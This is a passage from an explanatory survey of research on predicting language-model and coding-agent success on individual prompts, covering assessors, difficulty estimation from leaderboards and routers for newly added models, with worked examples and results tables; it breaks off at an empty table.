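In an example with ten prompts, ranked from the highest assessor score to the lowest, the model gets the first four right, the fifth wrong, the sixth and seventh right, and the last three wrong. If the company accepts all ten answers, 60% are right. If it accepts the top seven, six are right, or 86%. If it accepts only the top four, all are right. If it tolerates an error rate of up to 20%, it can therefore accept 70% of the prompts, but only 40% if it tolerates up to 10%. PredictaBoard calls the share of prompts that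 can be accepted at a given tolerance the predictably valid region.

The curve depends only on the order of the scores, and the cut-off comes from the graded test results. A company with a new model would need new grades to find the cut-off again, even if the assessor's ranking carries over perfectly.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 language models on MMLU-Pro. For each model they trained 12 assessors, one for each combination of four kinds of text description and three classifiers, for a total of 492. Each assessor covered only one model, and they left assessors that work across several models to future work.

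Even with thousands of graded answers from the target, most of the assessors were close to guessing, and only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7. The best language model was right 75% of the time, so only a small improvement was needed to keep errors under 20%, and the best pairs of model and assessor could accept a good share of the prompts at that level. At an error tolerance of 10% the share fell drastically, and at tolerances stricter than 5% it was almost zero for every pair. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, so no single assessor was best.

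The scores may be low partly because MMLU-Pro is a single benchmark, so an assessor gains less from recognising where a question came from. Some of the models were also very weak, and AUROCs were high only for accurate models. For inaccurate models, the richest text descriptions gave the worst probabilities, probably because the assessors had fitted noise in the training data.

Pacchiardi and colleagues listed the worst mistakes that one of the best assessors made about the August 2024 version of GPT-4o: the five questions the model got wrong despite the highest predicted chances of success, and the five it got right despite the lowest. The first five were short and often looked straightforward, while the other five were very long and many concerned law or engineering. One of the long questions described a shop owner who carried cash from Detroit to Canada every week without declaring it,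 and the assessor gave GPT-4o a 35% chance of answering correctly. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider such estimates reasonable and attribute the surprises to GPT-4o. But the assessor seems to have relied heavily on length and subject, which are poor guides to any particular question.

They then tested the same assessors on BIG-Bench Hard without further training. The language models were the same, minus three versions of GPT-4o that had no results there, so only the prompts were new. Ranking got worse, and calibration worsened most. The best pairs on MMLU-Pro were no longer the best on BIG-Bench Hard, so a company could not have used results on the first benchmark to choose an assessor for the second.

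### Describing prompts by what they demand

A description of a prompt's difficulty might carry over to new kinds of prompts even if text descriptions don't. *General Scales*, by Zhou and colleagues, therefore rates each prompt on 18 demands. Eleven ratings cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people think, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the prompt is and how much work it involves. The amount of work matters because a long list of easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a single one. Each scale has a written guide that defines levels from 0 to 5 and above, with examples. For instance, a classic puzzle asks where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. It may get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

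The ratings don't depend on how any language model performed on the prompt. A 4 for logical reasoning should mean the same in a law exam as in a chemistry test, even though the two texts have few words in common.

Zhou and colleagues compared assessors based on these ratings with two that used the text itself. One used the average of the prompt's word vectors, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text. The table shows average AUROC, with ECE in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate target models.

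| Assessor | New prompts | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings, one assessor per model | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Demand ratings, one assessor for all 15 models | 0.838 (0.020) | 0.812 (0.029) | 0.735 (0.049) |
| Word vectors, one assessor per model | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Fine-tuned Llama, one assessor per model | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

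The fine-tuned model falls behind the ratings in AUROC only as the prompts become less familiar. On new benchmarks, the word vectors do slightly worse than guessing on average, and for some of the strongest models their AUROC is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing (0.398 for GPT-4o and 0.404 for OpenAI's o1). Averaged word vectors are an old and simple technique, so beating them is weak evidence for the ratings, and the comparison with the fine-tuned model is more convincing.

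Assessors reached an AUROC of 0.75 on entire benchmarks that were absent from training, which suggests that the earlier pessimism about the inherent predictability of language models was premature. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their figures are not directly comparable. But single-model assessors were close to useless on several unfamiliar groups in the 2024 study, whereas here they kept a good part of their predictive power when the prompts were described better.

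Much of that predictive power comes from features that have little to do with ability. An assessor given only three features (how unusual a prompt is, how much work it involves and how hard its answer is to guess) reached 0.742 on new prompts and 0.644 on new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, six of the 19 measures were almost as good as all of them (0.742 against 0.747), and using only those six would make the ratings considerably cheaper.

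The results for reasoning models are less encouraging. When the benchmark was new, AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard prompts, since the strongest models still succeeded fairly often at the highest level of demand. If they are right, the ratings will need higher levels as models improve, and an assessor trained on older records will have few examples of prompts that a new leading model fails.

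### Whether any of the models were new

The main assessors in the *General Scales* study were all single-model assessors, and the universal assessor in the table's second row was not tested on held-out models. Even for models it had seen in training, it ranked prompts from new benchmarks slightly worse than the separate assessors did. The drop was largest for o1, the strongest model, where AUROC fell from 0.710 to 0.671.

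Zhou and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in 2026, still with 15 models and 63 tasks. In the supplement, they again describe their approach as building separate assessors, and they still report the universal one among the additional analyses. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a related paper from February 2026, adds ratings for four propensities, such as risk aversion, and compares assessors with and without these ratings on 12 models. It splits its data by prompt, so it doesn't test assessors on new models either.

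One of the additional analyses in the 2025 version suggests how demand ratings could be applied to a new model. Zhou and colleagues use a model's results to estimate its ability on each of the 18 scales, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. These profiles show differences that an average score does not. Llama-3.1-405B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of a reasoning model had nearly the same accuracy, 68.3% and 69.8%. But they probably fail on different questions, because knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training in step-by-step reasoning raised logical ability even in small models.

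To turn a profile into a prediction, they compare each ability aₖ with the corresponding demand dₖ and combine the results without training a classifier:

S = [ (σ(a₁ − d₁)ʳ + … + σ(a₁₈ − d₁₈)ʳ + uʳ) / 19 ]^(1/r)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Rasch model, and u measures how easy the answer is to guess. The exponent r controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Suppose there are only two scales, and the model's ability is 2 levels above the demand on one and 1 level below it on the other. Its chances of success on the two scales taken separately are 88% and 27%. With r = 1, S is their ordinary average, 57%. With r = 0.25, the weakness counts for more and S is 51%.

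The best setting they tried was r = 0.25, with an average AUROC of 0.757 and an ECE of 0.106. That is well below the trained assessors on familiar tasks, even though the abilities came from the same set of prompts as the test, which should have helped. Still, the formula is the same for every model, so adding a model requires only its ability profile. The drawback is that a profile needs many prompts. The full set has 16,108 and a reduced version has 6,179, compared with 100 in the 2024 study.

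Demand ratings describe new prompts well, and a short behavioural profile describes a new model with little testing. Neither study combined the two, although Zhou and colleagues mention a better description of the model as a way to improve their universal assessor. Testing the combination on held-out models, with calibration measured as well as AUROC, would come closer to answering the company's question than anything in either study.

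### A profile without grades

The newest work with held-out models, *Agent Behavior Maps* (October 2026), predicts a model's success without grading that model first. It covers 100 open-weight models acting as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Two of the models each attempted 250 tasks, which produced a record of 500 attempts and 10,388 steps. The researchers then computed how likely every model would have been to take each step in this record. A model's likelihoods form its profile. To predict how often a model would succeed on 50 other tasks, the researchers used the success rates of the models with the most similar profiles among the other 99.

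The predicted and actual success rates had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for a prediction from the model's size. The typical error was 9 percentage points. Some of that error must be noise in the test, because with only 50 tasks, chance alone shifts a success rate of 50% by about 7 points.

These predictions cover only a model's overall success rate, so they can help set the level of an assessor's probabilities for a new model but can't indicate which tasks it will fail. They also require the likelihood the model assigns to a given text, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model but many commercial providers don't reveal. The saving could still be large for an agent, since one attempt at a task can take dozens of steps.

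## Leaderboard data: estimating difficulty for new tasks and new agents

Leaderboards for coding agents often record which agent solved which task. An item response model fitted to these records cannot estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has attempted. If a formula can estimate that difficulty from a description of the task, the item response model becomes a prompt-only cross-model assessor, with ability serving as the agent's profile.

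### Difficulty from the text of a question

Truong and colleagues replace the separate difficulty of each question with a formula, a method they call amortized calibration:

δⱼ = w·eⱼ + b

Here eⱼ is the question's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers from a small Llama model. The list w has one weight for each number, and b is a constant. Fitting finds the weights that make the recorded right and wrong answers most likely. Estimating the difficulty of a new question then takes one pass through the small model instead of answers from dozens of models.

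They tried this on their 183 models and 22 datasets, with a separate formula for each dataset and another for all the datasets together. In both training and test data, the predicted difficulties fitted the results about as well as difficulties estimated from the models' answers. The training result means little for the separate formulas, because each has 4,096 weights and the average dataset has only about 3,600 questions, so a formula can reproduce almost any set of difficulties. The test result is better evidence, but it covers only datasets that were also used in training.

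They predicted unseen models' ability from training computation, but estimated the questions' difficulty from models' answers instead of predicting it from the questions' text. Their AUROC of 0.82 therefore doesn't show how accurate the predictions are when both ability and difficulty are predicted.

### An agent's ability in two parts

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, meaning the tools, instructions and other software around the model. The same pair rarely appears on two leaderboards, but individual models and scaffolds often do. Ge and colleagues therefore give each part its own ability and add them:

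P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task)

This puts the results of four benchmarks on one scale. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug reports from Python projects, and SWE-bench Pro has harder ones from a wider range of projects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has command-line tasks. In GSO, an agent must speed up a program until it runs at least 95% as fast as an expert's version.

To predict β for a new task, Ge and colleagues use 15 ratings of the task and an embedding of its text and reference solution, the correct fix stored with the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads the issue text, the tests and the reference solution, then rates 12 properties, such as how much debugging the task needs. GPT-5.4 explores the repository, the project's collection of code, and rates three more, including the repository's size. A ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, then predicts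 the task's difficulty from the embedding and the ratings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regression starts at −2 and adds 0.6 for each point of solution complexity and 0.3 for each point of codebase scope. A task rated 4 and 2 has a difficulty of −2 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 1. A language model with ability 2.5 in a scaffold with ability −0.5 has a total ability of 2, so its log-odds of success are 2 − 1 = 1 and its chance of success is 73%. In a better scaffold, with ability 0.5, the same model has an 88% chance. A weaker model, with ability 1, has a 38% chance in the first scaffold. As in the Rasch model, tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent.

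The good fit is weaker evidence for adding the two abilities than it seems, because other ways of combining them fit almost as well. On SWE-bench Verified, the sum gave an AUROC of 0.939, the larger of the two abilities alone gave 0.937, and their product gave 0.933. Terminal-Bench offers a better check, because its makers ran every language model in the same scaffold. Model abilities estimated from those runs alone had a correlation of 0.974 with those from the full data, although those runs cover about a third of the agents in the full data. The scaffold abilities are less certain, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once, and for those nobody can separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

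### Four tests of prediction

Ge and colleagues held out different parts of the records in four tests:

- New tasks: the agents are familiar, but the tasks have no results. The baseline gives each agent its average success rate on every task.
- New responses: agents and tasks are both familiar, but some of the results are missing. The comparison is an ordinary Rasch model with one ability per agent.
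- New agents: the tasks are familiar, but the pair of language model and scaffold is not. The baseline is the share of other agents that solved the task.
- New benchmarks: a whole benchmark is missing from training. The baseline is the language model's average success rate.

All figures in the table are AUROC. The oracle is a Rasch-type model fitted to all the results, including those it has to predict, so its scores serve as an upper limit. For new tasks, the table shows results for the version that uses both kinds of description. For new benchmarks, it shows results for the version that uses ratings alone, which did best there.

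| Test | Benchmark | Baseline or comparison | Method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| New tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| New tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| New responses | SWE-bench Verified | 0.940 | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| New responses | SWE-bench Pro | 0.875 | 0.870 | 0.919 |
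| New responses | GSO | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| New responses | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.935 |
| New agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| New agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| New benchmarks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| New benchmarks | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The method's main limit is that its "new" agents are only unseen combinations of familiar parts. If the records contain model A in scaffold X and model B in scaffold Y, the test may include model A in scaffold Y. The formula has no ability value for a language model that appears nowhere in the records, and Ge and colleagues left agents with such models out of the tests. The method therefore can't make predictions for a newly released language model until someone supplies its ability in another way.

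### How much of the AUROC comes from the tasks

In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) measured how much pooling strong and weak agents inflates AUROC. They collected results for 497 agents, built from 216 language models, on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. When every task was given the same difficulty, differences in agent ability alone produced an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised this to 0.806. The fully fitted model reached 0.937.

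The same effect appears in the new-task test by Ge and colleagues, where a baseline with no information about the tasks still scores between 0.656 and 0.732. Their 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified should therefore be compared with the baseline's 0.718, not with 0.5. The predicted difficulties close 54% of the gap between baseline and oracle on SWE-bench Verified, 41% on SWE-bench Pro, 35% on GSO and 30% on Terminal-Bench.

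The new-agent result needs even more caution. For any one agent, the Rasch formula ranks tasks by difficulty, which is nearly the same as the baseline's ranking by how many other agents solved them. Almost all of the gain from 0.852 to 0.930 must therefore come from ranking strong agents above weak ones. That helps someone choosing an agent but does little for a company that has already chosen one and wants to know which tasks to check.

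To avoid the problem, Krsteski and Meyer compared predicted difficulty with fitted difficulty inside each benchmark. Without using reference solutions, they predicted difficulty from a description of the task and its environment, and from measures of how uncertain several small language models were about each next word in a piece of reasoning about the task. The rank correlation was 0.399 for new tasks from familiar benchmarks and 0.225 for tasks from benchmarks absent from training. With the best of four regression methods, the predictor identified the harder of two tasks from an unfamiliar benchmark 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

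Some of the difficulty in leaderboard data also comes from faulty tasks. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit that found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 often-failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One flawed task had a prompt that lacked necessary information, and only 9% of attempts succeeded, although the predictor had rated the task as about average. An assessor trained on such records partly learns which tasks in a benchmark are faulty, which doesn't help it predict results on other tasks.

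### Information that a user doesn't have

The best predictions by Ge and colleagues rely on the reference solution and the tests, which a benchmark designer has. But a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug has no solution yet, and often no test for the bug. Ge and colleagues also measured AUROC on new tasks as they gave the rating models more information, starting with only the issue text.

| Information used for the ratings | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
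|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent's average success rate) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Issue text | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Issue text and repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| The same, plus tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

The second and third rows are closest to ordinary use. Leaving out the tests and the solution removes almost none of the gain over the baseline on Terminal-Bench, more than a third of it on SWE-bench Verified, and all of it on GSO. The loss on GSO is probably so large because a GSO task without its test script is little more than the name of a function to speed up.

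Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, found an even stronger dependence. Using data on 45,769 tasks, they predicted whether a single agent, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder in a scaffold called OpenHands, would solve a task at least once in up to eight attempts. Because there was only one agent, differences in ability between agents could not inflate the AUROC. The AUROC was 0.863 with all 54 features, 0.846 with only features of the reference solution, such as the number of deleted lines and of separate edits, and 0.599 with only features of the prompt. The prompt features measured grammar, such as pronouns per sentence, rather than what the issue was about, which may explain why they did worse than ratings by a language model.

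Features of the repository alone, which users have, reached 0.839. Al-Haque and Johnson split the tasks at random, and the average repository supplied about 29 of them, so the predictor could learn the agent's success rate on each repository. If the insurance company's programmers use an agent on one large codebase, these features will be nearly the same for every task and can't help to rank them.

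### Do different agents find the same tasks hard?

All of these predictions assume that the tasks that were hard for earlier agents are also hard for new ones. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026), in *DARE*, tested this on the 125 agents with results for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They split the agents into two groups in several ways, ranked the tasks by failure rate in each group, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.921 between earlier and later submissions, 0.894 between stronger and weaker agents, 0.914 between agents using one common scaffold and all others, and 0.808 between agents using OpenAI's models and those using Anthropic's, where the groups had only 12 and 9 agents.

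The stable order over time suggests that old records can be useful for a new model. However, these correlations are between group averages, in which differences between individual agents largely cancel. Task rankings from single agents match less closely. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compared the success rates of the same model, Qwen3.5, in two scaffolds on 7,102 shared tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.67. Chance differences between attempts must account for some of the disagreement. The scaffold also affected the average success rate, which was 47% in one and 33% in the other.

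Lee and colleagues then predicted failure rates on four sets of tasks, leaving each set out of training in turn. They used 151 features, many of them taken from the reference solution. The rank correlation between predicted and actual failure rates ranged from 0.476 to 0.621. It was lowest on SWE-bench-Live, the only set from outside the original SWE-bench.

They set the level of the predictions using the results of two older agents on the new tasks, one built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one on GPT-4o. This correction did not always get the level right. Of the four sets, SWE-bench Verified had the best ranking but the largest average error, 25 percentage points. Among tasks with a predicted failure rate of 40 to 60%, the median actual rate was only 24%. Most of the other agents were probably stronger than the two used for the correction. A company that sets the level with an old model's results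 would likewise overestimate how often a better new model fails.

### When the language model has no record

Under the Rasch model, a completely new language model needs only an ability estimate, and an experiment by Ge and colleagues shows that a few results may be enough to make one. They held out 30 agents, each made of two familiar parts, and estimated their abilities on SWE-bench Verified. Estimates based on prior knowledge of both parts were off by an average of 0.79 in log-odds, enough to turn a true 50% chance into 69% or 31%. A method that began with almost no information about the agent reached the same accuracy after about ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, prior knowledge of the parts made little difference.

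Ten results from a new model can therefore replace the information the formula would have had about a familiar one. The cost is small by the standards of agent testing. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $715 to $935 for running a frontier model once on all 500 tasks, so ten tasks would cost less than $20. But the difficulties of those tasks must already be known, and such a short test can only estimate the model's overall level.

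It may even be possible to estimate the agent's level without running it. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicted a language model's overall score on four agent benchmarks from its results on about 100 ordinary test questions, in areas such as planning, code and following instructions. The prediction for each of 14 models came from a fit to the other 13. The average error was under 4 percentage points, at less than 1% of the cost of the full benchmark. If the difficulties of the benchmark's tasks are known, each overall score corresponds to one ability, from which the Rasch formula could give the chance of success on each task. *PACE* predicts only overall scores, and with 14 models the error could easily be larger for a model of an unfamiliar kind.

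Another approach is to let the new agent start and predict the outcome from its behaviour. Shi and colleagues trained one pair of classifiers per benchmark on other agents' runs. The classifiers use signs such as repeated edits, error messages and test results, and stop the run when success or failure seems nearly certain. On SWE-bench Verified, they stopped about 35% of a held-out agent's runs early and predicted the outcome correctly for about 95% of those. Part of the input again came from the reference solution, though most of the useful signal came from the agent's behaviour. Each held-out agent was a combination of a language model and a scaffold, so the training data could still include the same language model in another scaffold.

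## Routing tests: scoring models added after training

Routers choose one model from a pool for each question. They offer another test of cross-model assessors because new models keep joining the pool. The test works only for routers that estimate each model's chance of success. RouteLLM instead predicts whether the stronger of two models would beat the weaker one on a given question, according to Moslem and Kelleher's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*.

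Most routers need retraining before they can use a new model, but three recent ones can predict a new model's success without retraining, from a short record of its results. The insurance company needs the same kind of prediction when its provider replaces the old model.

### A new model as a list of error rates

In *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025) describe each model by a "correctness vector", a profile of its right and wrong answers like the one built from 100 reference prompts. A long vector can lead to overfitting, so they reduce it to the model's error rate on each of several groups of prompts.

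In the clustering version, an embedding model turns a large set of ungraded prompts into vectors, and the K-means algorithm sorts these into K clusters of similar prompts. The router then assigns a smaller set of prompts with known answers to the same clusters. Every model answers the smaller set, and its error rates in the clusters become its profile. For a user's prompt, the router finds the nearest cluster and picks the model with the lowest value of

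error rate in the cluster + λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters.

Suppose the insurance company's questions fall into three clusters, with 20 graded questions in each (the numbers are invented). The company has just added a new model.

| Cluster | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Policy wording | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
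| Legal rules | 8 of 20 (40%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

If cost doesn't matter, the router sends sums to the old model and everything else to the new one. With equal numbers of each kind of question, 18% of the answers are wrong, compared with 23% for the new model alone and 27% for the old one. If the new model's price adds 0.10 to its score, the router also sends legal questions to the old model, which scores 0.40 on them against the new model's 0.45. But with only 20 questions per cluster, the error rates have standard errors of about 7 to 11 percentage points, so the difference between the models on legal questions could easily be chance.

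The learned version lets a prompt belong partly to several clusters. If a question about a deductible is 70% policy wording and 30% sums, the new model's predicted error rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25% = 14.5%, and the old model's is 24%. The router learns to set these weights from the training models' graded answers.

The clustering version uses older models' records only to help choose the number of clusters. It estimates the new model's error rates from that model's own answers and forms the clusters from ungraded text. Yet this version gave the best trade-off between accuracy and cost in most of the tests. In this study, learning from other models' errors added little to what a new model's own record could provide.

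### What the error bound promises

Jitkrittum and colleagues also bound the router's excess risk, which is how much more often its chosen model is wrong than the model chosen by the best possible rule with the same budget. Let Δ be the gap between a model's chance of error on one prompt and its average error rate in a cluster. The theorem states that the excess risk is at most the largest Δ for any model and cluster, averaged over prompts and pools of models. However, the proof in the appendix only establishes a bound twice as large.

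The theorem assumes that prompts come from a mixture of K groups and that the router knows the true error rate in each group. It therefore doesn't account for the error in estimating those rates from only a few graded answers.

The bound is small only if each model is about equally likely to fail on every prompt in a cluster. This is far from true for questions with a definite answer, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question has an error chance of either 0 or 1. If such a model fails on 30% of a cluster, Δ is 0.7 on those prompts and 0.3 on the others, an average of 0.42. With the factor of 2, the bound on how much more often the router is wrong than the best rule is at least 84 percentage points, which is too loose to be a practical guarantee. The theorem is more useful as a description of what good clusters would look like.

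### Past results as input to a language model

*ICL-Router* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the profile to a language model as input. "ICL" stands for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input. Hundreds of full questions would make the input very long, so the system compresses each question into a single vector.

The router is a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, and a small network called a projector converts the vector into input for the router. Training has two stages. In the first, the router learns to reconstruct the question from the vector. Without this stage, routing accuracy was more than 2 percentage points lower. In the second, the router receives 500 question vectors, each paired with "Yes" or "No" for whether the target model answered correctly, and learns to predict whether the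 same model will answer another question correctly. The probability it gives to "Yes" is the target model's score.

The router is a cross-model assessor in the full sense because it uses the same weights for every target model and only the profile changes. The 500 questions are all hard ones that few models in the pool could answer, presumably because easy questions reveal little about how models differ. Even a good model may fail most of them, so the router must learn from its training models how success on these questions relates to success on ordinary ones.

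### A router that trains once

*Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (Lai and Ye, September 2026) presents RouteFM, a router that learns from thousands of small routing problems, called episodes. Each episode has 6 to 24 unnamed models, 8 to 1,024 past results for each, and 16 to 32 new prompts on which RouteFM must predict how well every model will do. The tasks and models change between episodes, so RouteFM can't rely on a model's identity and has to learn to interpret past results. The data contain about 1.7 million results. After this pretraining, the router's weights stay fixed.

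RouteFM condenses each model's past results into 24 vectors, but it also uses the new prompt to draw on individual results, because success on a similar question may matter more than the overall record. It then compares all the models in the pool before scoring them. When Lai and Ye removed this comparison in a test with eight past results per model, the quality of the chosen answers fell by 1.3 points out of 100.

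The comparison also makes RouteFM less like an assessor, because a model's score can change when another model joins the pool, even if its own chance of success on the prompt stays the same. Part of the training also minimises regret, the gap between the best available answer and the chosen one, which rewards good choices whether or not the scores are accurate probabilities.

### How many results a new model needs

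The table compares the tests of added models.

| Router | Pool | Models added after training | Graded answers per new model | Comparison with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Model Routing | One of 112 models, two of 11 | A third of the 112, about half of each 11 | A tenth of the prompts | Almost no loss on the pool of 112 |
| ICL-Router | 8 open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 5 | 500 | None; compared with another router that accepts new models |
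| RouteFM | 9 models that can process images | Each of the 9 in turn | 0 to 64 | Better than refitted rivals from 8 results |

Grading a new model's answers to a tenth of the prompts can still be a lot of work. RouterBench, one of the three collections that Jitkrittum and colleagues used, has 36,497 prompts in Lai and Ye's version. A tenth of that is about 3,600, which is enough to train a single-model assessor. But Jitkrittum and colleagues' router had far less data on the new models than the retrained router they compared it with, which learned from the new models' answers to 70% of the prompts. The retrained router was also simple, with a separate linear predictor for each model, so a better one might have opened a larger gap.

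ICL-Router's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.9% on familiar benchmarks as the five models were added, and from 66.4% to 69.9% on new ones. The router clearly used the new models, though a rule that always picks the strongest model would also improve when stronger ones are added. With the original eight models, cutting the profile from 500 questions to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on familiar benchmarks and 1.1 on new ones. A profile of 1,000 questions did slightly worse than one of 500.

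In the RouteFM test, the eight existing models had 64 results each. With eight results from the ninth model, RouteFM outperformed all the rival routers, which Lai and Ye had refitted on the same data. But it needed 16 results from the ninth model to do better with all nine models than with the original eight. These model results came from the same datasets as the test questions, so a company with many different kinds of questions would probably need more.

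Lai and Ye also trained the same network from scratch on a fifth of the new benchmark, and it did worse than the frozen router at every number of past results tested. Training the frozen router further on that data made almost no difference, changing its quality by at most 0.13 points.

### Why a good router can be a poor assessor

A router compares models on the same prompt, whereas the insurance company needs to compare prompts for the same model. Suppose model A has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly and model B has a 70% chance. A router that puts these chances at 30% and 20% still correctly picks A. It could give the same two numbers for every question and be right whenever A is the better model, but those numbers wouldn't help the staff decide which answers to check.

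In the Rasch model, the log-odds of success for two models on the same prompt differ by (θ_A − δ) − (θ_B − δ) = θ_A − θ_B, where θ is a model's ability and δ is the prompt's difficulty. The difficulty cancels out, so the stronger model has the better chance on every prompt. If models differed only in overall ability, a shared assessor could rank prompts very well for all of them, while the most accurate router would always choose the strongest model. Routing can improve on that choice only where models have different strengths, which is also where a shared ranking of prompts fails. A cross-model assessor can therefore be good at predicting error and still give poor routing results.

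Calibration matters more when models differ in price. If the expensive model's score includes a 0.10 penalty for cost, the router should choose that model only if its chance of success is more than 10 percentage points higher than the cheaper model's. Even then, only the difference between the two predicted probabilities has to be right, so overestimating both by 20 points doesn't change the choice.

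A router can be useful even when its assessor is weak. In the example with three clusters, the router cuts the error rate from 23% to 18%. On the same 60 questions, the assessor's AUROC for the new model is only 0.66, because it gives every question in a cluster the same score.

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use concordance to measure how well a router ranks models. Among all pairs of models where one answers a prompt correctly and the other doesn't, concordance is the fraction in which the router scores the correct model higher. This resembles AUROC, but it compares models on the same prompt instead of prompts for the same model. Suppose model A alone is right on 25 prompts and model B alone on 5. A router that always scores A higher has a concordance of 25/30, or 0.83, even if it uses no information about the prompts. If its scores never change, its AUROC for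 each model is 0.5.

On five benchmarks with fixed pools, the 12 routers compared had concordances from 0.64 to 0.89. These figures are not equivalent to an assessor's AUROC, because a large part of the concordance may come from identifying which models are strong.

### Always choosing the strongest model

The plainest test of a router is whether it beats the single model with the best average. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested ten routing methods on common data, and several, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did not reliably do so. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies for the benchmark's pool of 20 small models:

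| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A correct model whenever one exists | 91.6% |

The best router gained 4 points over the best single model, but a rule that picked a model based only on the dataset would have gained 5. Most of the router's benefit could therefore come from distinguishing mathematics from programming rather than from predicting success on individual prompts. On questions that at most three models could answer, the best router picked one of those models only about a quarter of the time.

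Lu and colleagues found much the same with 21 routers, including the clustering method from Universal Model Routing. The routers favoured the models that were strongest overall, and chose almost the same models for hard prompts as for prompts in general. Ten times more prompts, a larger text encoder and further training raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points, which left the routers 13 points below perfect routing.

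Some of that gap might be luck, since one of many models will often guess right. Lu and colleagues checked this by sampling ten answers from each model and counting the majority result. The accuracy of a perfect choice fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so random variation between answers explains little of the gap. But a model can still have a consistent habit that happens to give the right answer, and a router would struggle to predict that from the question.

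Other recent studies also find that routers often fail to beat the best single model. *LLMRank* (2025) reports that many routers learn to send most prompts to the best model at a given price. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar data when cost didn't matter. *Routeability Before Routing* (2026) recommends checking whether routing could improve results for a pool of models before comparing routers.

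A router may reach high accuracy even when its training labels are unrelated to the prompts. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the cheapest model was the correct choice for 79.3% of prompts. A router trained on randomly shuffled labels also scored 79.3%, by choosing that model every time.

### The three routers against simple rules

The best evidence that a router goes beyond such rules comes from ICL-Router. With its original eight models, the models it chose were right 76.3% of the time on familiar benchmarks, compared with 73.2% for choosing the best model for each benchmark. On new benchmarks the lead was smaller, 66.5% against 65.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the router matches models to individual questions. But most of the gain on familiar benchmarks came from MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, which cover 14 subjects and 23 kinds of task, so the router might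 have achieved it just by recognising the subject or task.

Jitkrittum and colleagues' router beat a rule that ignores the prompt over a wide range of costs on two of their collections. It did less well on unfamiliar prompts. When they built it on questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and tested it on benchmark questions, the main clustering version did not match the accuracy of the best single model at any cost level. A version that described prompts by seven attributes, such as whether they need several steps of reasoning, matched that accuracy, but at 97% of the single model's cost.

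Lai and Ye tested all three routers on the benchmark with images. The table gives the average quality of the chosen answers, out of 100. The last column shows the scores for a rule that always picks the model with the best average in the past results.

| Past results per model | RouteFM | Universal Model Routing | ICL-Router | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
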